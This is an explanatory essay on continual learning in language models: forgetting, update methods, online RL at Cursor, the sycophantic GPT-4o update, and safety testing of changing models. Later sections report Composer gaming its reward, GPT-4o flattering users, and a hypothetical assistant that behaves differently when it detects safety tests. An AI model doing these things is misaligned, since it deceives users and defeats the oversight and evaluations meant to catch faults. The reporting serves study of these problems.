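Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. Training on A and B together leads the model to the weights (3, −1), the only ones that bring the error to zero. Chen and colleagues rate replay as the most direct way to reduce forgetting, but it takes the most storage, and privacy concerns can stop a company from keeping old data. Someone who updates another developer's open model usually doesn't have the old data.

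A penalty on change needs no old data. It charges the model for moving its weights, so training prefers small changes:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3-w_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2\right]$$

The lowest point is at (2, 1), where the model answers 3 for A and 2 for B, both wrong by one. Better versions of this method protect only the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Here, $w_1$ matters for both A and B, so protecting it means learning less of B.

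Sparse updates change only a few weights, ideally ones that the new fact uses and the old facts don't. In sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model has a bank of memory slots. Each input uses only some of the slots, and training changes only those. The method depends on having slots that other facts rarely use. The toy model has no such weight, because $w_1$ affects both tasks and $w_2$ has no effect on B. Harrington and colleagues mention the method but don't include it in their comparison.

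Adapters leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of extra ones. For the toy model, the adapter for B would add (2, 0) to the weights. With the adapter on for B and off for A, both answers are right. However, someone has to store an adapter for each task, the system has to pick the right one, and answers take slightly longer. If the adapter stays on all the time, the weights are (3, 1) again and the model gets A wrong.

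The most common adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of rank 128 have about one million in total.

Self-distillation uses the old version of the model as a teacher, so training pulls the new version towards both the new answers and what the old version would have produced. If the developer still has A's input, the old version supplies the answer 2, and training arrives at (3, −1) without A's original label. If the developer has only B's input, the old version supplies 1 where the new answer is 3. Equal pull from both then gives an answer of 2. Self-distillation can therefore preserve skills well but have trouble replacing facts. It also requires running a second model during training.

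### Eight methods for one model

Harrington and colleagues tried two methods from each of four families.

The first family of methods changes only the prompt. In GEPA, a language model reads failed attempts and suggests changes to the system prompt. GEPA then tests the new prompts on a sample of questions and keeps the best. ACE maintains the playbook of short entries that *Continual Learning Bench* also tested.

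The second family trains all the weights on questions paired with correct answers. Its two methods are ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT, which adds self-distillation, using the model from the previous stage as the teacher.

In the third family, reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored attempts. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

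$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and right answers get a reward of 1, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the right answers and about −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A reward indicates only whether an answer was right, so GRPO cannot teach the model a new name that it never guesses. The other method, SDPO, trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.

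The fourth family of methods compresses text into numbers that the model can use directly. Cartridges freezes the model and trains a set of stored keys and values, the numbers that attention uses to look things up. A set the length of 2,048 tokens replaced the roughly 500 Wikipedia articles of the first stage and a growing number of articles in later stages. In-place TTT makes small changes to some weights while the model reads an input and undoes them before the next input.

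### What happened to the changed and stable facts

Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation, and every stage also used the same 50 stable facts. A question might ask for São Paulo's twin city, with "Buenos Aires" as the right answer. An answer counted as a hit if it shared enough words with the right one, so "Buenos Aires, Argentina" would pass. The table gives either the share of hits, where 1 is perfect, or the difference from the untrained model in percentage points.

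| Method | Changed facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.18 in the first stage, 0.24 in the third | Fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| ACE | Smaller gain than GEPA | Smaller fall than GEPA |
| SDFT | Little learned | Fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 |
| SDPO | Little learned | Smaller fall than SDFT |
| GRPO | +1.6 points on average, +6.2 in the second stage | No clear loss |
| Cartridges | −0.8 points on average | Roughly steady |
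| In-place TTT | Close to the untrained model | Roughly steady |

On these figures, self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of old facts without teaching it new ones, which Harrington and colleagues call "catastrophic memorizing". GEPA gained the most new knowledge but also lost stable facts. Among the methods that trained the weights, only GRPO improved without an obvious drawback.

However, most of the damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned up the test. Many of the "changed facts" were reformatted text, reordered lists or other edits with nothing to learn. For the cleaned version, they kept only kinds of fact with a single checkable answer, used a language model to discard cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT then did no harm to scores on stable facts, but they also taught the model nothing. SDPO lowered those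 scores only slightly. On changed facts, SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

The cleaned test is the better evidence, and it supports the more modest conclusion that, at this scale, none of the methods for training weights did much damage or taught the model much. Even the original differences were small. With 50 questions, GRPO's best gain of 6.2 points is about three questions, and SDFT's loss is seven or eight.

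The training was also very light, with each weight-training method making a single pass through 500 examples, or about 16 updates. If the 50 validation facts were not among the 500 training facts, as is normal, fine-tuning on the 500 could hardly have taught the model the other 50. GEPA may have had an advantage because it tested its prompts on a validation set of changed facts and wrote some of the new facts into the prompt.

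None of the eight methods was retrieval. A frozen model with the current Wikipedia article in its context would presumably have answered most of these questions, so this experiment gives little reason to update a model's weights with facts that anyone can look up.

### Skills, share prices and web apps

Harrington and colleagues ran three other tests in which facts were less important than skills. To compare methods over a sequence of $K$ stages, they used two formulas. Here $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on stage $j$'s test after training on stage $i$, and $R_{0,j}$ is the untrained model's accuracy:

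$$\text{backward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k})$$

Backward transfer measures how later training changed accuracy on earlier tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with a task before the model had trained on it. Suppose a model trains on three tasks in turn, and by the end its accuracy has dropped from 60% to 50% on the first task and from 40% to 36% on the second. Backward transfer is the average of −10 and −4, or −7 points. If accuracy on the second and third tasks had risen by 5 and 3 points before the model trained on them, forward transfer is the average of those gains, or 4 points.

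The first test trained the model on using software tools, then on questions about company accounts, then on biology. GEPA's accuracy on the accounts questions rose by nearly 40%, then fell almost to its starting level during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

GEPA's collapse is less serious than it looks. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt tuned for biology could fail on accounts without any loss of knowledge. A developer could also save the accounts prompt and reuse it, but couldn't restore overwritten weights without a saved copy.

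In the second test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in chronological order. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years but reached about 62% on later ones. GRPO got worse, probably because a noisy reward often reinforces a wrong answer. GEPA added generic financial advice that didn't help with future years.

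The 62% accuracy is weak evidence of a lasting skill. By the end of the sequence, the only later reports left were presumably the 50 from 2020. In that case, 62% would be 31 correct predictions, compared with about 25 from guessing.

The third test used working copies of web apps. In the email app, for example, the model had to create a label, rename it and attach it to a particular message. A program checked the app's state after each step. With an ACE playbook, the larger Qwen3-32B completed 46.5% of three-step jobs, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B completed none without training and 40% after fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs. The fine-tuned model completed 6.7% of ten-step jobs.

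Neither gain clearly shows a model learning from its own work and applying it to new jobs. ACE had no separate set of test jobs, so some of its gain may come from having already tried the same jobs, and Qwen3-8B was copying a better model. Apart from Qwen3-32B with its playbook, all the results for these methods come from Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The researchers warn that the methods might rank differently with larger models or models that reason.

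### Losing the ability to learn

Training can also make a model worse at learning later tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning and then on HoVer-hard, where the model writes search queries to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about 0% within 40 training steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. The same model without the maths training learned the task normally.

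Their remedy, Fast-Slow Training, divides what the model learns between its prompt and its weights. In the main runs, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts after every six weight updates. Reinforcement learning then trains the weights with those prompts in the context. The idea is that advice about one task can go into the prompts, which are easy to replace, so the weights don't have to change as much.

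To measure how far a model has moved, Tiwari and colleagues used the KL divergence between the trained model and the original:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t P_{\text{new}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(t)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens $t$. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and about 0.37 if the old model gave two tokens 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%. At the same accuracy, models trained with Fast-Slow Training had a divergence up to 70% lower than those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

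Models trained with Fast-Slow Training also kept more of their ability to learn. After maths training, one learned HoVer-hard about as well as a model with no earlier training. In another run, the task changed every 200 steps, from HoVer to predicting program output and then to physics. On the second task, Fast-Slow Training gained 21.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

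The method was better on single tasks too. It reached reinforcement learning's best accuracy with a third to about 70% as many training steps, depending on the task. But GEPA added 18% to 48% more attempts to each step, and on the program task a step took twice as long. The method still used 16% to 51% fewer attempts in total because it needed fewer steps.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, wrote the changes to the prompts, but its help doesn't seem to explain the gain. The gain came from revising the prompts as the weights changed. When the researchers ran GEPA only once, at the start, with the same kind of help, and then trained with that prompt fixed, the model scored 41.5% on the program task. Reinforcement learning alone scored 41.4%, and Fast-Slow Training scored 43.7%.

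The model from Fast-Slow Training depends heavily on its evolved prompt. In a separate comparison on the program task, it scored 43.1% with the prompt and 25.1% without it, while the model from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1% without one. Part of the skill is stored outside the weights, so copying the weights alone would lose that part, and it is hard to say whether the model or the whole system has learned the task.

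### Continued pre-training on newer text

Harrington and colleagues gave their model a few hundred facts at a time. Another approach is to resume pre-training on billions of tokens of newer web text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The knowledge cutoff was August 2024 for Gemma 3 1B and December 2023 for the other five. The new text was about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled between each model's cutoff and June 2025. The researchers then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from daily news.

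Scores on news from after the cutoff rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 gained the most, 0.09, while the smallest Llama lost 0.01. Models originally trained on more text for their size tended to gain less, though six models are too few to establish this. Scores on news from before the cutoff also rose, by an average of 0.027. Each model's average across thirteen other tests of language and reasoning stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

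Replay of old text explains the lack of forgetting. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The crawler had visited the rest before, so every batch of "new" text included many old pages. Old copies of Wikipedia pages make a model's knowledge of Wikipedia years out of date, but they may also help the model retain what it already knows.

#### Gains and losses behind the averages

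The averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. On true-or-false questions from before its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across 191 trained versions of the models, Öncel and colleagues found roughly this relationship:

$$\text{spoiled} = 0.60 \times \text{corrected} + 2.5\ \text{percentage points}$$

A version that corrects 20% of its answers would also turn about 14.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that no setting they tried avoids this trade-off.

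Much of this apparent forgetting probably reflects lucky guesses rather than lost knowledge. On true-or-false questions about events after OLMo 2 7B's cutoff, the extra training turned 13.1% of its answers from right to wrong, a higher share than for older events. The model could not have known most of those answers beforehand, so many must have been guesses. Some correct answers about older events were likely guesses too, so the formula overstates how much the models forgot.

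#### Events later than all the training data

To check whether the models had only memorised news stories, Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages that appeared after the latest training text. Five of the six models improved on these too, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence of more current knowledge and reasoning rather than recall.

It also raises a doubt about the main result. If scores rise almost as much on events that the training text could not have covered, much of the gain may not come from learning about particular events. A further experiment supports this doubt. The researchers trained the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on three consecutive half-years of text and tested it after each one.

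| News questions from | Before training | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

Forgetting did not build up over the three rounds, and the final model did about as well as one trained on all the text at once. On questions from early 2025, the score rose by 0.082 in total, but 0.059 of that came from the first round, which included no text from late 2024 or 2025. Adding the text from early 2025 raised the score by only 0.013, less than the 0.015 by which it can change when the same training is repeated.

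The models may have become better at answering this kind of question, or picked up background that stays relevant for a year or more. Either would be useful, but neither shows that a model has learned what happened last month. The training text was also poorly suited to teaching recent events, because it consisted of educational pages, and only about 1% of the news questions came from articles in it.

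### Why developers still issue new versions

Small updates take little computing, so their expense doesn't explain why developers mostly keep to separate versions. Each training stage in the Wikipedia study took an hour or less on eight processors. Öncel and colleagues used a single machine for each run and found that scores stopped improving after about a third of the training. They also found that LoRA, at a high enough rank, performed almost as well as full training and saved memory but not time. Chen and colleagues consider retraining the largest models from scratch too expensive to do often, which is an argument for updating an existing model.

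Öncel and colleagues recommend adding the new text before a model learns to follow instructions, so the developer has to repeat the later stages of training after each update. Those stages can interact with the update in unexpected ways. For example, training on people's preferences increased the gains in OLMo 2 7B but slightly reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B.

The developer then has to test the updated model, because thousands of individual answers can change while the average score stays the same, and a customer may depend on one of them. If the weights changed every day, the developer would have to test every day or accept that its test results no longer apply to the model people are using. Numbered versions let the developer return to the previous weights if something goes wrong.

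Serving many users is another obstacle, at least for personal updates. A provider can process many people's requests together efficiently because they all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that giving each user different weights would destroy much of this efficiency. Storage would also be a problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would take up 16 million gigabytes. Adapters would need much less space, but still far more than a note saying that Ternus runs Apple, which takes up less than a hundred bytes.

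The essay also describes experimental models that change some of their weights as they process text. Google's Titans has a small memory network that updates itself when its input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds. When a model learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other from its context, ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language. A version with three update speeds nearly matched the scores for learning each language alone. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest experiment with Hope's methods used an 8-billion-weight Llama, so it isn't clear how well either would work in a leading model.

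According to the essay, weight updates will probably appear first where a provider can calculate them once and share them among many users, or where a company pays for its own regularly updated copy. Sharing keeps the efficiency of a single set of weights, and products that retrain on their users' behaviour can work this way too. But storing one customer's private files in a shared update would risk exposing them to other customers, so personal information will probably stay in notes even if the shared weights start to change more often.

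## Products retrained on their users' reactions

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, in which a model predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor suggests the edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a huge record of which suggestions people accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on that record. The company releases new versions of the model throughout the day, while most providers release one every few months.

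The process is a loop with six steps:

1. **Serve.** Cursor gives users the current version of the model.
2. **Collect.** The editor records each suggestion and how the user reacted.
3. **Score.** A program turns each reaction into a number, the reward.
4. **Update.** The training program changes the weights to raise the average reward.
5. **Test.** Cursor checks the new version for faults. Jain doesn't describe this step for Tab, but Cursor's coding agent goes through it.
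6. **Replace.** The new version goes out to users, and the loop starts again.

For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Jain illustrates the scoring with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is:

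$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The average reward is positive only if the chance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would lower that threshold to 10%, so by setting the rewards, Cursor's staff decide how many bad suggestions a good one is worth. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

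To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the model. The method lets the model act with some randomness, then changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes that action. $J$ is the average reward. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The reward $R$ scales the move, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

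Suppose the model shows its suggestion half the time in one kind of situation, and a single weight controls how often it does so. With the usual formula for turning a weight into a probability, the last factor is 0.5 whenever the model shows the suggestion. Each acceptance then pushes the weight up by $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, and each rejection pushes it down by 0.125. If users accept 40 out of 100 suggestions, the total push is $15 - 7.5 = 7.5$ up, so the model will show suggestions more often in that situation. If users accept only 10, the total push is 7.5 down. At 25 acceptances, the pushes cancel out.

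The formula holds only for actions taken by the model being updated. After one update, the recorded suggestions come from an older version, so Cursor needs users to react to the new version before it can update the model again. This is why it releases versions so quickly.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01. Most of the gain seems to have come from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected. This helps programmers, since bad suggestions interrupt their work, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

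A separate filter can also keep bad suggestions from reaching users. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, had a filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%, apparently based on the estimated chance that the user would accept them. Cursor preferred to change the main model so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Developers normally train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but a user isn't. Training on real conversations avoids having to simulate the user.

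Each round uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs the new version through its tests. If nothing has become significantly worse, the company releases it. A round takes about five hours.

Cursor then ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. With the retrained Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error. The agent's basic coding ability also comes from sources other than users' reactions. Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

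Composer also learned some reward hacking from this loop, which means earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. The model began to produce broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded attempt carried no penalty, so it was better than a valid attempt that would earn, say, −0.1 on average. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

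The other habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer lost nothing by asking a question instead. It started to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's scoring rule similarly does not penalize it for showing nothing. Cursor wants this in a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but a programmer who has asked an agent to change code usually wants the change.

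Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulations do, because people trying to get work done will notice failures. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. This claim depends heavily on that condition, because although broken tool requests annoy people, other faults please them.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

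OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

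OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

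In an invented example, someone asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on users' votes gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the votes count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely even though the main signal hasn't changed.

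OpenAI has not published the actual weights it gave the signals. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately after the withdrawal, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the votes.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before its release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the model.

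The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that OpenAI had just added to the training, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people vote for flattery, a model trained on their votes will flatter more and then score well in a test that counts votes. Finding the fault required a standard that did not depend on users' immediate reactions. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

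By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it started to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small changes as well as large ones.

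### Who runs the learning

People managed the learning at both companies. Cursor's staff chose the rewards and corrected them when Composer exploited a gap. OpenAI's staff combined the signals, weighed the test results and reversed the update. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that learning in AI is normally "outsourced" in this way to experts, who collect the data, design each stage of training and adjust it when it goes wrong. By contrast, a child given a new toy can decide whether to experiment with it, copy a friend or ask an adult.

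They propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns from observation by predicting what comes next, as a language model does in pre-training. System B learns from action by trying things and receiving rewards, as Tab does. System M, for meta-control, determines when the other two learn and from what data.

When a robot learns to open drawers, System A can learn from videos that drawers slide, so System B can try different pulls instead of every possible movement. Some pulls will fail, which gives System A examples of stuck drawers that the videos did not include. System M monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors. It can have the robot explore when predictions about a drawer are poor and plan its movements in advance when they are good. It can also replay stored experiences while the robot rests.

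System M's rules stay fixed during the robot's life. Dupoux and colleagues compare them to tendencies that animals inherit, such as a human baby's attention to faces. They suggest finding good rules with two nested loops. In the inner loop, Systems A and B learn over a simulated lifetime. In the outer loop, a program scores the whole lifetime and adjusts the starting design of all three systems. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so it would need millions of simulated lifetimes. The researchers call the architecture a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

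They also claim that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. That is true of each version of Tab, whose weights stay the same until the next version replaces it. But Cursor as a whole responds to its users within hours, and the product has learned by the competence definition of learning. Their claim that people run the process is better supported, because engineers built every step of Cursor's loop.

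A System M might not have prevented the failures at these companies. Composer's reward showed no problem while the model was avoiding risky edits, so a controller that measured success by that reward would have had nothing to correct. Dupoux and colleagues recognise a similar danger and compare it to addiction in animals, which pursue signals such as pleasure that don't always match what is good for them. In their proposal, people would still design the environments and the score for each lifetime, so they would still have to choose the right thing to reward.

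### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system learns, the harder it is to control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a related argument about safety testing. A government institute's findings about a frozen model apply for as long as people use that model, but if the weights changed during ordinary use, the findings would describe a model that no longer existed.

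The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have good reasons, training on their satisfaction makes it refuse less often. This feedback doesn't distinguish honest users from criminals, since a criminal who gets help is satisfied too. CodeBot might also become more cautious when a prompt resembles a safety test, which would make later tests less informative.

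Retraining could also make a model forget to refuse harmful requests, because that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Testing more often would help, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

#### Testing and reversing each update

A company can avoid much of this problem by updating its model in separate steps. It trains a new version, tests it, gives it to a few users and keeps the old weights in case something goes wrong. GitHub does this for the part of Copilot that suggests edits. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and runs them on a set of test cases. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use them in their daily work, and the best ones handle a small percentage of real requests.

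The Oxford essay accepts that developers can retest separate updates, and its author thinks leading models are still far from learning continuously. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also says leading models don't yet learn continually. Cursor and OpenAI both release separate versions, so retesting each one is a good answer to the Oxford argument for current products, provided the tests check for the right faults and the company has time to notice any faults they miss.

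The GPT-4o update shows how hard those conditions can be to meet. It went through every stage of OpenAI's process, but the problem became clear only about three days after the release began. At one version every five hours, Composer could go through 14 versions in that time. If each version builds on the one before, going back to the last good one would also throw away any real improvements made since.

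A fault can also spread to the next model before anyone finds the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and some of the model's outputs containing it were used to train later models. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product's prompt. The mentions of goblins were harmless, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

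#### Systems that learn separately for each user

Testing every version becomes much harder if a system learns something different from each person. With a million users and daily updates, a company would have a million versions to test every day. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems. They also apply the argument to systems with frozen weights, because notes and long conversations can change behaviour too. Long conversations have already weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests.

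They propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves on the day of release. Before release, evaluators would put copies through long simulated histories with ordinary and hostile users, pausing the learning at intervals to run safety tests. The results could train a monitor that predicts how a particular user's copy will change. Developers could also limit how much a system learns between checks, and pause or reverse the learning if its behaviour became hard to predict.

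Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that this may not work if small differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, just as small disturbances can lead to very different weather. A single simulated history that ends badly proves that a system can go wrong, but real users may give it experiences that the simulations left out, so even a thousand that end well don't rule out failure.

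## Models trained on their own answers

Cursor and OpenAI got part of their training signal from users. A developer can instead train a model on its own answers, a method called self-training. Models can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, so if self-training worked without any outside check, a model could keep improving with no new data.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) compared learning with and without an outside check in a very small setting. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. A learner had to identify a hidden program from its output of zeros and ones. The researchers built 11,250 such programs, including repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier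 bits, and picked 48 as targets.

For each target, the learner received eight bits and selected a program that fitted them. In each of 14 rounds, it then received one more bit and could change its selection. In the closed version, the new bit was the selected program's prediction. In the other two versions, it was the true value at a position in the sequence. One version picked the position at random, and the other picked the position where the most likely programs disagreed most.

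| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on 64 further bits | Programs identified | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selected program's prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| True value, random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True value, most uncertain position | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

The last column counts a failure as 15 rounds. The selected programs in all three versions matched every bit the learner had accepted, so agreement alone was not enough to tell which version was improving.

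### How much the small experiment supports

The closed version had almost no chance of doing better. A fixed program always agrees with its own predictions, so the learner never got a reason to switch programs. There are 256 possible 8-bit sequences, so on average about 44 of the 11,250 programs fit each one. The other two versions received up to 14 more true bits, which is usually enough to single out one program. Their advantage is not surprising, since they had up to 22 bits of evidence and the closed version had 8.

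The outside source was also unusually helpful. It never made a mistake, and because every value was either zero or one, marking a value wrong revealed the right one. By contrast, marking a model's answer to a maths problem wrong rules out only that answer.

None of these loops used a language model. A language model can give several different answers to one question, so there are answers to select from even without outside help. The results in the table don't rule out that this kind of selection works.

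The paper's subtitle makes the much broader claim that self-improvement and the singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use this term for building explicit models of how something works, such as programs or equations, and testing them against something independent. A neural network that does this also counts. The researchers also accept that chess programs can improve through self-play, because the rules determine who won, and that models can improve by running code or submitting proofs to a checker. With these exceptions, the claim mostly rules out loops in which one model both produces the answers and judges them. It does not rule out training on automatic tests, which is already common.

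Their best argument against the closed loop is mathematical. Suppose a developer trains a new model $R$ on the unfiltered output of an old model $Q$. The average training penalty is:

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term is the randomness in the old model's output, which the new model can't change. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when $R = Q$, so perfect training would produce an exact copy. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as choosing which outputs to train on.

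### Information and the work of using it

A related argument concerns information. Let $M$ be some fact about the world, $D$ everything a learner has received, and $Y$ whatever the learner produces from it. The data-processing inequality is:

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model's training data end before Apple announced Ternus as its new chief executive. The model can write a million articles about Apple and train on them, but their content can't depend on the announcement. One might name Ternus by luck, but the model would have no way to tell that this guess was right.

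The same is true of any learner, but this doesn't rule out a model getting better at some things by working on what it has. The inequality limits the total information but doesn't measure the work needed to use it. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would need a while to find them.

Zenil and colleagues make this point with a list of $n$ entries, one of which carries a mark. The list determines where the mark is, but a learner that has inspected only $b$ entries has, on average, this many bits of information about its position:

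$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

Specifying the position of the mark in a list of eight entries takes 3 bits. A learner that inspects four entries finds the mark half the time, which gives it all 3 bits. Otherwise it learns that the mark is in one of the other four places, which gives it 1 bit. The average is 2 bits. The learner can get more information by inspecting more entries, even though the list never changes.

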